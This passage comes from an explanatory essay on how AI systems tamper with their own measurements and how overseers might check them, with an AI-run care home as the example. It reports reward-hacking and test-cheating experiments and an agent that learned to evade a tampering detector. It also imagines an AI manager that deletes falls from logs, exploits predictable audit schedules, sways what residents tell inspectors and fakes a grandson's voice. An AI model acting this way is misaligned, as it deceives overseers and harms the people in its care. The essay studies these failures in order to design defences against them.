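Nobody has perfect approval for a real task, so in Camera Dropbox Heath replaced it with the difference between two simple classifiers' estimates. One classifier estimated how likely a situation and action were to belong to a round in which the agent did the task properly, and the other how likely they were to belong to a round of camera-blocking.

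In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Heath acknowledges that the classifiers may have been too weak to train any coherent behavior. These pilots don't show whether longer training would produce a competent, honest agent or bring the blocking back.

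The classifiers also had an advantage they would lack in a care home, because in a simulated grid the researcher knows which rounds involved a blocked camera and can label them.

### Paying less when a detector fires

Developers can also keep ordinary training and subtract reward whenever a detector flags tampering. This doesn't require predicting consequences, and it actively discourages tampering, whereas decoupled approval only removes the gain from it.

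The best recent evidence for this approach comes from programming. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on the internal states of the language model Qwen3-8B as it wrote code, then used the detector's score as a penalty during reinforcement learning. Without the penalty, 82 to 91% of the solutions that passed the tests did so by cheating. With a strong penalty, the share was 1 to 5%, and the model still produced honest, correct solutions.

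Part of their success came from labelling an attempt to cheat as cheating even if it failed. On tasks where the model could edit the tests, detectors trained only on successful cheating scored between 0.13 and 0.65 at recognising attempts, where 0.5 is chance. Detectors trained on attempts scored between 0.96 and 1.00. By the same logic, a manager that deletes a fall from the log should receive the penalty even if a carer has already told the inspector about it.

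A system trained against a detector may learn to avoid detection instead of giving up the behavior. In the apple game, Uesato and colleagues built a detector that caught all tampering by an avatar trained without it. Using the detector as a penalty during training reduced tampering from 6% to 2% when the ratings were out of the avatar's reach, but when they were stored in the blocks, within its reach, the avatar tampered in 84% of rounds.

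A detector's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a penalty. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) also found this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, which tested a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on three tasks. In one, a medical chat, the model learned to agree with patients who suggested a wrong diagnosis. Better-designed detectors reduced this to about the rate of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no harm to its medical answers. Across all three tasks, however, Wong and colleagues conclude that no method removed cheating completely without some loss of performance.

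Difficulty also affected cheating. On hard programming problems, every run without a detector ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set. This fits earlier evidence that models cheat when honest work can't succeed. An AI care home manager would probably need less policing if it had a target it could reach.

Uesato and colleagues recommend combining penalties with approval, so that penalties discourage the tampering a detector finds and approval removes the gain from tampering the detector misses. They also suggest using a detector only to decide whether to deploy a finished system. Training then puts no pressure on the system to satisfy the detector.

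### What the overseer of a care home would have to foresee

An overseer who approves staffing plans has to know how staffing affects people. In the earlier example, proper care subtracts 2 points but cuts the risk of a fall, which subtracts 10 points, from 40% to 10%. If the overseer believes that the risk under neglect is below 30%, she will rate neglect above care, and the manager will learn to neglect residents without falsifying anything. She therefore can't underestimate that risk by more than ten percentage points, and falls are among the easiest harms to count. She would have much less evidence if she had to predict whether moving a resident to another floor would make him lonely.

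The overseer also needs to know the present situation, because both methods assume that she rates an action in the circumstances the manager faces. Whether a resident needs a second carer tonight depends on how steady the resident was this morning, and the overseer may know that only from the manager's notes. MONA removes the reward for writing a false note today to win approval next week, but the manager can still be rewarded for describing the resident falsely in the request for approval itself.

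MONA would separate the evening's staffing decision from the morning's log entry, so a clean log would no longer reward the neglect that came before it, and the residents would get their care. But leaving a fall out of the log can also be a single step. If the log still earned its own rating, the manager would gain by leaving out the falls that happened anyway, and the overseer couldn't disapprove of an omission she didn't know about. Developers could stop rewarding the contents of the log, which would remove the gain from omissions but also any reward for accuracy.

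A series of acceptable steps can also add up to something bad. Heath gives the example of a medical system that orders unnecessary tests, each of which a doctor could defend. In a care home, bringing one sociable resident down to the day room is kind, and an overseer would approve it each time. After 15 approvals, the cameras would show a lively room, but the residents who most needed company would still be upstairs.

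The amount of approval needed is also a practical problem. The avatars in the apple game trained for roughly 100 million steps, more than any human overseer could have rated. Uesato and colleagues point to other approval-based systems that learned simple video games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, and they expect people to find it easier to rate high-level actions than low-level ones. An overseer could reasonably judge a weekly rota, a menu or a physiotherapy plan, but not every adjustment to the heating.

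Under decoupled approval, she would also rate plans that the manager never carried out, so she could not check those ratings by visiting afterwards. For example, she might rate a proposal to halve the night staff on a floor that kept its full staff all month.

A detector needs less foresight, but someone must supply confirmed examples of tampering. Jiang and colleagues had another language model label each attempt, using the original files, the final files and the results of hidden tests that the coding model could not touch. The nearest equivalent in a care home is a count of falls by someone who doesn't depend on the manager for information.

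## Independent checks on how people are actually doing

Detectors and overseers both need facts that don't come from the manager. American inspectors happened to get such facts from hospital bills. Designers can also arrange for them deliberately, and several have tried.

### How often to audit

In the earlier fall-log example, proper care scored −3.9 a night and neglect with every fall left out of the log scored −1, because the evaluator assumed that only 10% of clean logs hid a fall. Suppose an auditor checks the residents on a randomly chosen share of nights, a, and finds out whether anyone fell. The evaluator scores those nights on what the auditor found and subtracts a further penalty, F, if the log left out a fall.

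On an audited night, care scores its true value of −3. Neglect scores −4, and the penalty takes off another 0.4F on average, since 40% of those nights include a hidden fall. Over all nights, the averages are:

- care, falls logged: −3.9 + 0.9a
- neglect, falls left out: −1 − (3 + 0.4F)a

Care scores higher when a, the share of nights the auditor checks, exceeds 2.9/(3.9 + 0.4F), where F is the penalty. With no penalty, the auditor would have to check 74% of nights. A penalty of 20, twice the harm of a fall, lowers this to 24%, and a penalty of 50 to 12%.

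These rates are high enough to make the manager provide care but not to make it log falls honestly. It could provide care and still leave out the falls that happen anyway, for an average score of −3 − 0.1Fa. It would hide a fall only a quarter as often as the neglectful manager, so the penalty deters it less. Without a penalty, honest logging never scores higher. With one, it scores higher only when a exceeds 9/(9 + F), which is 31% at a penalty of 20 and 15% at a penalty of 50.

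Developers can set a training penalty as high as they like, but training may have little effect if the penalty is rarely applied. If they set F at 1,000 and audited one night in 140, a neglectful manager would be penalized only about once in 350 nights.

Audits also help establish how far to trust the logs from nights that nobody checked. If a manager hides a fall on 40% of nights, ten randomly chosen audits have about a 0.6% chance of finding none. An inspector choosing between two trained managers could therefore identify the neglectful one with only a few audits, without needing a penalty. Audits help much less during training, because a clean log still scores better than a logged fall on every unaudited night.

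All of this assumes that the manager can't tell which nights the auditor will check. If it can, it will provide care and keep an honest log on those nights, and neglect the residents and omit their falls on all the others. That beats constant care at any audit rate below 100%, however large the penalty, because the manager never hides a fall on an audited night. A predictable schedule reveals part of the same information, so if the auditor never works at weekends, the manager will neglect the residents then.

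The auditor may also be careless or dishonest. With a penalty of 20, an auditor who misses half the hidden falls would have to check 49% of nights instead of 24%. An auditor who always reports a quiet night is worse than no auditor, because an evaluator who trusts the report will score the night 0 instead of −1.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In many industries, the company under audit hires and pays the auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a certified firm, which measured pollution on three visits. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit. At most plants, this was less than the cost of doing the work, so some auditors had presumably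 taken no readings.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. The researchers chose about half at random for a new system, which changed several things at once:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so plants could not shop around for a lenient one.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
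- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the same colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors. The comparison showed that auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93% of plants as compliant, including 73% just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it. The colleges' readings put 59% of plants over the limit.

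Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants where they had nothing to gain from a good result. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Almost all the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. It falls to 0.14 or 0.11 if the researchers cap the most extreme readings, though they give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

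Plants probably cleaned up because the regulator acted on bad reports. It kept its harshest penalties for large violations, and in the year before the trial it had cut off the electricity or water of about one plant in ten. An honest audit of a care home would help residents much less if nobody acted on it.

The trial can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced all the changes together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the pay had a separate effect, but that comparison was not randomized. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay without re-checks, for instance, could easily leave plants bribing auditors as before.

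False reporting continued at a lower level. Auditors under the new system still placed 39% of plants just below the limit for airborne particles, compared with 14% in the repeated readings. Plants also knew the audit dates in advance, so they could run their filters properly for a day. An unannounced second reading could reveal this, but the trial's pay formula would have counted the mismatch against the auditor, even though the plant had caused it.

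In an AI-run care home, the manager should not choose the auditor, pay for the audit or know its date, and someone else should repeat some of the auditor's checks. The same applies if the auditor is an AI model. If its developer sells it to the homes it audits, the developer has a reason to make the model lenient.

### Sending readings straight to the centre

Local environmental bureaus in China used to collect air-quality readings and pass them to the central government, which did not validate them. Because air quality counted towards local officials' promotion, they had both a motive and an opportunity to misreport it. The government removed the opportunity by connecting the monitoring stations to a system that reported readings in real time. The deadlines for cities that already published data were at the start of 2013 and 2014.

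*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compares readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after the exact date each city switched to automatic monitoring. The government had not changed the instruments or methods for PM10, the particles that the yarn in Xi'an kept out of the monitors, so an abrupt change at that date was unlikely to come from the equipment. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average after the switch. A satellite measure of haze showed no jump, which suggests that the air had not changed. The version published in 2022 describes the increase as immediate and lasting.

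Under-reporting was common but uneven. According to a 2022 summary by the American Economic Association, city-by-city estimates of the jump averaged 28.2 micrograms and were positive in more than 70% of cities and statistically significant in 33 cities. Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air, so people who most needed warnings tended to get the least accurate ones. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply after the switch, but the government was also publicizing air pollution at the time, so better data may explain only part of that rise.

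Real-time reporting makes it much harder for a bureau to lower a figure or drop the smoggiest hours before sending the data on. The old rules accepted a daily figure based on as few as 12 hours of readings and a yearly figure based on as few as 60 days, which left plenty of room to choose which readings to count. The new rules require 20 hours and 324 days. A station can still miss 41 days a year, and an operator who could choose those days would leave out polluted ones.

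The system can't correct a reading when someone alters the air before it reaches the instrument, as officials did with cotton yarn at an automatic station in Xi'an, but it does raise an alert when neighbouring stations disagree. Greenstone and colleagues also mention press reports of people spraying water in front of monitors, though they suspect this is less common than misreporting was. Nobody seems to have measured how many officials switched from misreporting to altering the air.

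A care home could copy this without buying new sensors by having its existing bed sensors and call bells report directly to the inspectorate, with a copy to the manager. This would work fairly well for falls but badly for pain, because someone has to judge a pain score and type it in, and direct reporting would not stop them from entering a false one.

### Falls the inspector already knows about

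An inspector can also test the record with events whose outcome she knows. *Recursive Binary Identification under Data Tampering and Non-Persistent Excitation* (Guo, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this for sensors that send only a 0 or a 1, such as a device that registers whether a truck's emissions exceed a limit. An attacker flips some of the 0s and 1s in transit, so the sensor's side sends extra 0s and 1s at agreed positions. The receiver counts how many of these arrive changed and uses those rates to correct the real readings.

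Suppose volunteers stage 50 falls beside beds with sensors, and only 30 appear in the care home's log. The manager seems to be deleting 40% of falls. If the log also shows 12 real falls, the best estimate of the true number is 12/0.6, or 20. But 50 staged falls give only a rough estimate of the deletion rate, and that uncertainty alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 16 to 26.

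If the manager also invents falls, the inspector can estimate that rate from nights that she knows were quiet. Let m be the share of falls that the manager deletes, i the share of quiet nights on which it invents one, and t the true share of nights with a fall. The log then shows a fall on a share of nights equal to

i + (1 − m − i)t,

which she can solve for t. This fails only when m and i add up to 1. If the manager deletes 60% of falls and invents one on 40% of quiet nights, the log shows a fall 40% of the time whatever happens, and no correction can recover the truth.

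The method assumes that the manager treats staged falls like real ones. If it recognizes every staged fall, it can record them all and still delete 40% of the real ones. The inspector would then estimate that it deletes nothing, and would trust the log more than if she had never run the test. Partial recognition causes a smaller error in the same direction. If the manager recognizes half the staged falls, about 40 of the 50 will appear in the log, and the inspector will estimate 15 real falls instead of 20.

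Guo and colleagues point out that an attacker may learn fixed positions, and they show that their guarantees still hold if the positions change over time. Changing the positions is enough when all the 1s look alike. Changing the timing of staged falls in a care home would not be enough, because a volunteer has no medical history, asks for no painkillers and isn't limping the next day. A manager that knows all its residents would probably notice. The most convincing staged falls would need to involve real residents, which nobody should arrange.

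The published tests don't settle how serious this is, because nobody in them was trying to tell known signals from real ones. The researchers tried the inserted signals only in simulation, against an attacker that changed signals at random with fixed probabilities. They also used emissions data from more than 100 heavy diesel trucks in Hefei, China, but they added the false labels themselves and gave their algorithms the rate of false labels.

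A known event tests only the parts of a monitoring system that it passes through, so where it enters also matters. Extra digital signals sent from the Xi'an station would have arrived intact despite the yarn in the sampling machine. An inspector who put air with a known amount of dust through the machine would have found a problem straight away. In a care home, a volunteer on the floor tests the bed sensor, the network and the log together, while a test message typed into the log tests only the log.

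### What a signature proves

An instrument can also sign its output, so that anyone can check which device produced a record and whether someone has changed it since. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the technical standard behind Content Credentials. A camera or editing program that uses them attaches a signed history to each file, including where the file came from and what edits followed. The signature depends on the file's contents, so it no longer matches if someone alters the file without recording the change. The absence of a history proves very little, because anyone can remove one and most cameras never add one.

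The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used physical versions of this idea for decades to check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors seal containers and install cameras in nuclear facilities, and the agency controls this equipment. When inspectors return, they measure the material and examine the seals, and they can tell whether anyone has opened a container or interfered with a camera.

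If the care home's cameras signed and dated their footage, and the manager had no access to the signing keys, it could not pass off an old night's footage as new or edit out a fall. It could still stage a lively day room for the cameras.

A signature also does not show that a recording is typical. The manager could forward signed footage of the 20 best nights in a month and claim that the other recordings had failed. Numbering the recordings, or sending them directly to the inspector, would reveal the gaps but not the reason for them.

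Signatures also come too late if the sensor itself is compromised. *SenTrojan* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated that an attacker with access to the hardware can corrupt a reading before the sensor digitizes it.

Another reason the IAEA's methods suit care homes less well is that a resident's condition changes from day to day, whereas stored nuclear material should stay where it is. An unbroken seal is therefore good evidence that nothing has happened to the material. Most of what matters in a resident's life also happens where a decent home would not install cameras.

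### Visits the evaluator chooses

At Theresienstadt, the SS controlled the date, the route and whom the delegate could talk to. A care home inspector can control all three herself by arriving unannounced, picking rooms from a list of residents, and talking to people where staff can't overhear and the manager has no microphones.

Choosing residents at random makes a large difference to whom an inspector meets. Suppose a home has 60 residents, and 15 of them spend their days alone upstairs. If the manager chooses whom the inspector meets, the inspector may never meet any of the 15, even if she talks to many people. If she picks five names at random, she has a 78% chance of meeting at least one of them, and with ten names the chance is 96%. She also needs a list that the manager didn't write, since the manager could leave people off. Payment records or a register kept by the local authority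 would do.

Private conversations let the evaluator check the log against people who were there. She can ask residents whether they have fallen this month and compare their answers with the entries. Doing this in a random sample of rooms gives her an estimate of how many falls the log omits, without staging any. The colleges in Gujarat did something similar. These checks also supply confirmed cases of tampering for training detectors.

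A resident may not tell a visiting inspector about a fall, because she has forgotten it or is afraid of being moved. She may also be fond of the assistant that reminds her to take her pills and not want to get it into trouble. An AI manager that talks to residents every day has many chances to influence what they tell inspectors. In such cases, reports from relatives and doctors, and physical signs such as bruises, are better evidence than the resident's own answer. Visits are slow and expensive, so an inspectorate would have to rely on cheaper records most of the time and use visits to check how reliable those records are.

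### More sensors or independent ones

Christiano and colleagues did not rely on extra sensors because they consider any success with them at best an "empirical contingency" that may not carry over to a more capable system, and because they think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to guard against one's own AI.

The field results don't contradict the first worry. Factory owners in Gujarat and local officials in China were ordinary people with limited time, and their schemes were simple. Auditors invented plausible numbers just under the limit, and the bureaus reported figures that were too low. Checks that stop such people may not stop a system that can plan around all the checks at once. The checks didn't fully stop even these people. False reporting in Gujarat fell by about 80%, and officials in Xi'an found a way to deceive an automatic monitoring station.

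The second worry looks less well founded, at least for opponents of this kind. Neither reform relied on adding instruments. In Gujarat, the auditors measured the same pollutants as before, but the reform changed who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work. For PM10, China kept its existing instruments and stopped local bureaus from handling the numbers. In Gujarat, independent checks also made some plants reduce their pollution, presumably because this had become cheaper than being caught. An optimizer that can improve the real outcome with reasonable effort may do so instead of looking for a way around each new check.

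This depends on the real improvement being achievable. In the worked example, care subtracts 2 points and prevents falls worth 3 points on average, so an honest manager can do well. If the target were out of reach, as with the programming tests that could be passed only by cheating, a manager facing audits would either fail or hide falls more carefully.

The case for independent checks is strong for today's systems and for the institutions that run care homes, but it weakens as systems get better at predicting or influencing the people who do the checking. Nobody knows how quickly. Researchers could measure this in the simulated home described earlier by giving a series of increasingly capable managers the same auditors and random audit schedule, then counting the hidden falls that the audits miss.

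## What an accurate record still leaves out

If the independent checks worked perfectly, every fall would be in the log, the cameras would film ordinary days, and the inspector would read every questionnaire. She would know a great deal about the residents but might still not know how well their lives were going.

### A diamond's location and a resident's wellbeing

Two inspectors could agree on every event in a resident's life and still disagree about whether she is doing well, because they have different views of what doing well consists of. People who have all the facts about a diamond, by contrast, will agree on where it is.

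Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) defines wellbeing as what is good for someone in itself, unlike money, which is good only as a means. Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people beyond any pleasure they bring or desires they satisfy.

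Even when every instrument works properly, each provides different evidence for each account:

| Account | Camera | Medical record | The person's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant experience | Smiles and winces | Likely causes of pain | How she feels, usually the best evidence there is |
| Satisfied desires | Whether some of the things she wanted happened | Whether she got the treatment she wanted | What she wants, but not always whether she got it |
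| Objective goods | Who visits her and what she does | Her health, if health is on the list | Whom she regards as a friend, but not whether they are sincere |

According to the encyclopedia, desire theories of wellbeing became dominant partly because economists found it hard to measure pleasure, which is inside people's heads, but could infer preferences from choices. In a care home, however, the manager decides what residents can choose between. If a woman picks soup over fish every day, we learn that she prefers soup to fish, but not whether she would have preferred a curry that nobody offered.

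Philosophers also disagree about whether a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that declines, if both contain the same total good. Even a record that shows the order of events correctly isn't enough to determine whether the order matters.

### The person as the last instrument

Suppose the manager phones a lonely resident every evening in a synthetic copy of her grandson's voice, and records the calls accurately in its log. On her next questionnaire, she truthfully writes that she is very content. Unlike an invented survey response, hers comes from a real person.

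The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* recounts a similar case from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. A businessman is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In a second version of his life, he feels exactly the same, but everyone is deceiving him for their own gain. For a hedonist, the two lives are equally good for him. For a desire theorist, the second is worse if he wanted real love and respect, and for an objective list theorist, it is worse if the list includes friendship and knowledge. The same holds for someone who is wrong about whether her husband is faithful, whether her work is useful, or whether she is free to leave.

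Whether the care home manager's calls have improved the resident's wellbeing also depends on the account chosen. If only feelings count, they have, because she is less lonely. On the other two accounts, they have mainly raised a measure of her wellbeing, namely how she feels. An inspector who wants to know whether a score rose because lives improved therefore has to take some view of what improves a life.

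### The experience machine

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument that a good life takes more than good feelings. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank. They would not know they were in it, and it would never break down. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in, because the machine "limits us to a man-made reality". If most people agree with him, the simplest explanation may be that contact with reality is good for us in itself.

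Most people refuse the machine as Nozick described it. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2014), 84% of respondents declined, but about a third of them gave reasons that ignored the terms of the offer, such as a worry that the machine would fail. People may also prefer whatever life they already have. To test this, *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (de Brigard 2010) asked people to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) reports that 87% of them would stay if their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50% if they were really a millionaire in Monaco. It also points out that this test has the opposite bias, because the machine is now the familiar life.

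Weijers then asked 82 people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and had been happier there, and 54.5% chose the machine for him. Rowland suspected that many of them valued reality but valued a large gain in pleasure more. He ran the experiment again with the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose the real one.

Rowland did not offer the hedonist's answer, that the two lives were equally good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this a severe flaw. It was probably less serious, because Rowland asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 thought the choice made no difference. The encyclopedia's "freebie problem" is a more serious limitation. When both lives are equally happy, choosing the real one sacrifices no happiness, so even someone who is 95% sure that only pleasure matters has a reason to choose it. The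 result suggests that few people are certain that reality is worthless, but it doesn't show how much happiness people would give up for it.

Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, replaced the machine with a pill that produces pleasant experiences, and acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. Unlike the machine, the pill lets people still see the world as it is. This choice is closer to one a care home might face, since staff can raise a resident's mood with medication without telling her anything false.

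According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hedonists' strongest reply is to admit that the machine seems a bad choice and explain why it would seem so even if only pleasure mattered. People who think about their own pleasure all the time enjoy reading, games and friends less, so we get more pleasure if we believe these things are valuable in themselves. It is no surprise that we have come to believe it. A hedonist could also object to the false grandson because the resident may find out, but that objection weakens as the manager gets better at keeping secrets.

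Most people seem to put some value on the truth, so an inspector should ask who is really phoning, as well as how the calls make the resident feel. These experiments don't refute hedonism, and they don't show that most people accept it.

### Wanting less

A resident can also know all the facts about her life and still give an unreliable account of how it is going. Suppose nobody has taken her outdoors for two years. At first she asked to go, then she stopped asking, and now she no longer wants to. She truthfully tells the inspector that she has everything she wants.

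People who have been deprived for a long time may come to want only what they can get. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum made this problem of adaptive preferences well known. According to desire theories, deception makes a life worse, but adaptation can make it look better, because the resident now has fewer unsatisfied desires. A hedonist would see a loss only if the resident would have enjoyed going out more than staying in. An objective list theorist could say her life is going badly if the list includes freedom or contact with nature.

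Something similar happens in health surveys. In *Health*, Sen (2002) contrasts people's own view of their health with what doctors observe, and warns that self-reported illness can be extremely misleading. In his comparison of two Indian states, people in Kerala lived much longer than people in Bihar but reported far more illness. Sen's explanation is that people with little education and few medical services may not recognise their conditions as illnesses. Some of the gap could also be because people who see doctors more often learn of more conditions, and people who live longer have more time to develop them.

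In *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, Onur and Velamuri (2018) compared survey answers with diagnostic tests on the same people and found that the answers substantially understated both high blood pressure and lung disease. This is weaker evidence of adaptation than it may appear, because high blood pressure often causes no symptoms to get used to. They also note that people's ratings of their overall health reliably predict mortality. A general question about health may therefore be more useful than a list of diagnoses, though an inspector can't learn from either what a resident has stopped hoping for.

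The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He can stay in the monastery or leave to work as a cook or a gardener. He stays because he knows nothing about the other two lives, although he might have been better off outside. Some desire theorists respond to such cases by counting only the desires people would have if they were fully informed. But no camera or questionnaire records what someone would want if she knew more. An inspector could get closer by having someone take the resident into the garden for a week and then asking her again what she wants.

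Relying on an objective list has the opposite risk. An inspector might mark down a contented resident for preferring her own company. Some philosophers avoid this by counting a good only if the person enjoys or wants it. The inspector then needs evidence about her feelings and desires as well as the good itself.

### Leaving the question to later people

Christiano and colleagues propose to avoid these disagreements by asking only questions with clear factual answers, an approach they call narrow elicitation. One such question is whether the caller was the resident's grandson, and an honest answer would expose the deception. The approach doesn't cover whether her life is good, because that question has no clear factual answer.

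Their 2021 report argues in an appendix that plain answers could still be enough to define an acceptable goal for a powerful AI. The procedure, in simplified form, is:

1. The AI considers many possible actions and honestly answers a person's plain questions about what each would do to her over the next day.
2. She picks the possible future version of herself that she would most trust to make the next decision. If one version missed a meal and another was fed, she would probably pick the second. She may also pick somebody else.
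3. The person she picked chooses a successor in the same way, and this continues through a long chain.
4. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

The AI predicts all the choices, so nobody has to wait for the chain to finish. The people at the start judge only what they can understand, such as whether they are fed and unhurt. People later in the chain have had time to learn and can judge harder matters, including what makes a life good.

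The AI can keep future people safe and hold resources for them until they decide what they value, without predicting their conclusions in detail. Whatever they value, they will probably be unhappy to find themselves dead or powerless. Christiano and colleagues accept that small mistakes could build up along the chain, but consider this unavoidable, since people's choices today already shape who they will be tomorrow.

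The argument assumes that an AI can keep people safe and fairly happy while it pursues complicated plans, that people are content to postpone the larger decisions, and that both the AI and the people reason competently. Christiano and colleagues offer the definition to show why narrow questions might be enough, and they don't claim that it is precise or even necessarily desirable.

The proposal resembles the informed-desire account of wellbeing because it relies on what people would want after learning more. But it doesn't assume that this account is true, since the last person in the chain might decide that hedonism is correct.

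Leaving the question of what is good for people to their later selves suits humanity's long-term future much better than it suits an 88-year-old in a care home, who may die before anyone has answered it. If she has dementia, her later selves may understand less than she does now, so she would have to choose someone else to decide while she still can. Christiano and colleagues want AI to do "the basics" in the meantime, according to people's current moral views. But people currently disagree about whether the grandson's voice is a kindness, so in her case the question can't be postponed.

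### Manipulation that nobody can see

The chain also depends on nobody corrupting the people in it. Christiano and colleagues decide against the obvious safeguard of asking the AI whether a person has been manipulated, because they doubt that the methods in their report could answer the question. If something changes a person's mind in a way that humans don't understand, narrow elicitation allows the AI to attribute the change to chance.

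One proposal tries to avoid having to define manipulation. In its example, a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible shows a woman a ten-second advertisement, and five years later she devotes her life to making paperclips. She could have seen many other advertisements, and beforehand she had no strong preference among them. Suppose there were 1,000, and in 999 cases her later self thinks that a life of making paperclips is a bad idea. The AI would give little weight to the one exception. This works because successful manipulation normally requires choosing an action very carefully, so it is rare among the possible actions.

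A second safeguard deals with an AI that makes its own users easy to please. The people judging a possible future would not be the ones living in it, so making its inhabitants less demanding would not raise the score. This resembles decoupled approval, in which the overseer rates an action the system did not take. In the care home, residents of another home could judge this one from honest answers about it, so the manager would gain nothing by persuading the home's own residents to expect little. But the outside judges might care about different things, which Christiano and colleagues list among the serious complications.

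Averaging works much less well on adaptive preferences, because they are not rare and nobody has to engineer them. Suppose the resident is now indifferent to whether she goes outdoors. In 990 of 1,000 possible futures that look equally good to her, she stays in and remains content. In the other ten, someone takes her to the garden and she wants to go back every day. In the average, the woman who loves the garden would be an outlier, just as the paperclip enthusiast was.

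Christiano and colleagues recognise a problem of this kind. If most possible atmospheres would slowly drive people mad, averaging would wrongly favour madness. They propose giving extra weight to conditions like those humans are adapted to. That probably favours the garden, but it gives little guidance on whether the monk should become a cook.

When a manipulator has searched for an unusual way to change someone's mind, it is easier to judge whether she was manipulated than whether she is doing well, because her wishes can be compared with those she would have in other possible futures. This comparison helps much less when ordinary circumstances have shaped her wishes. Someone then has to decide which alternatives she should experience before her answer about what she wants carries much weight, and it is hard to choose them without some idea of what is good for people.
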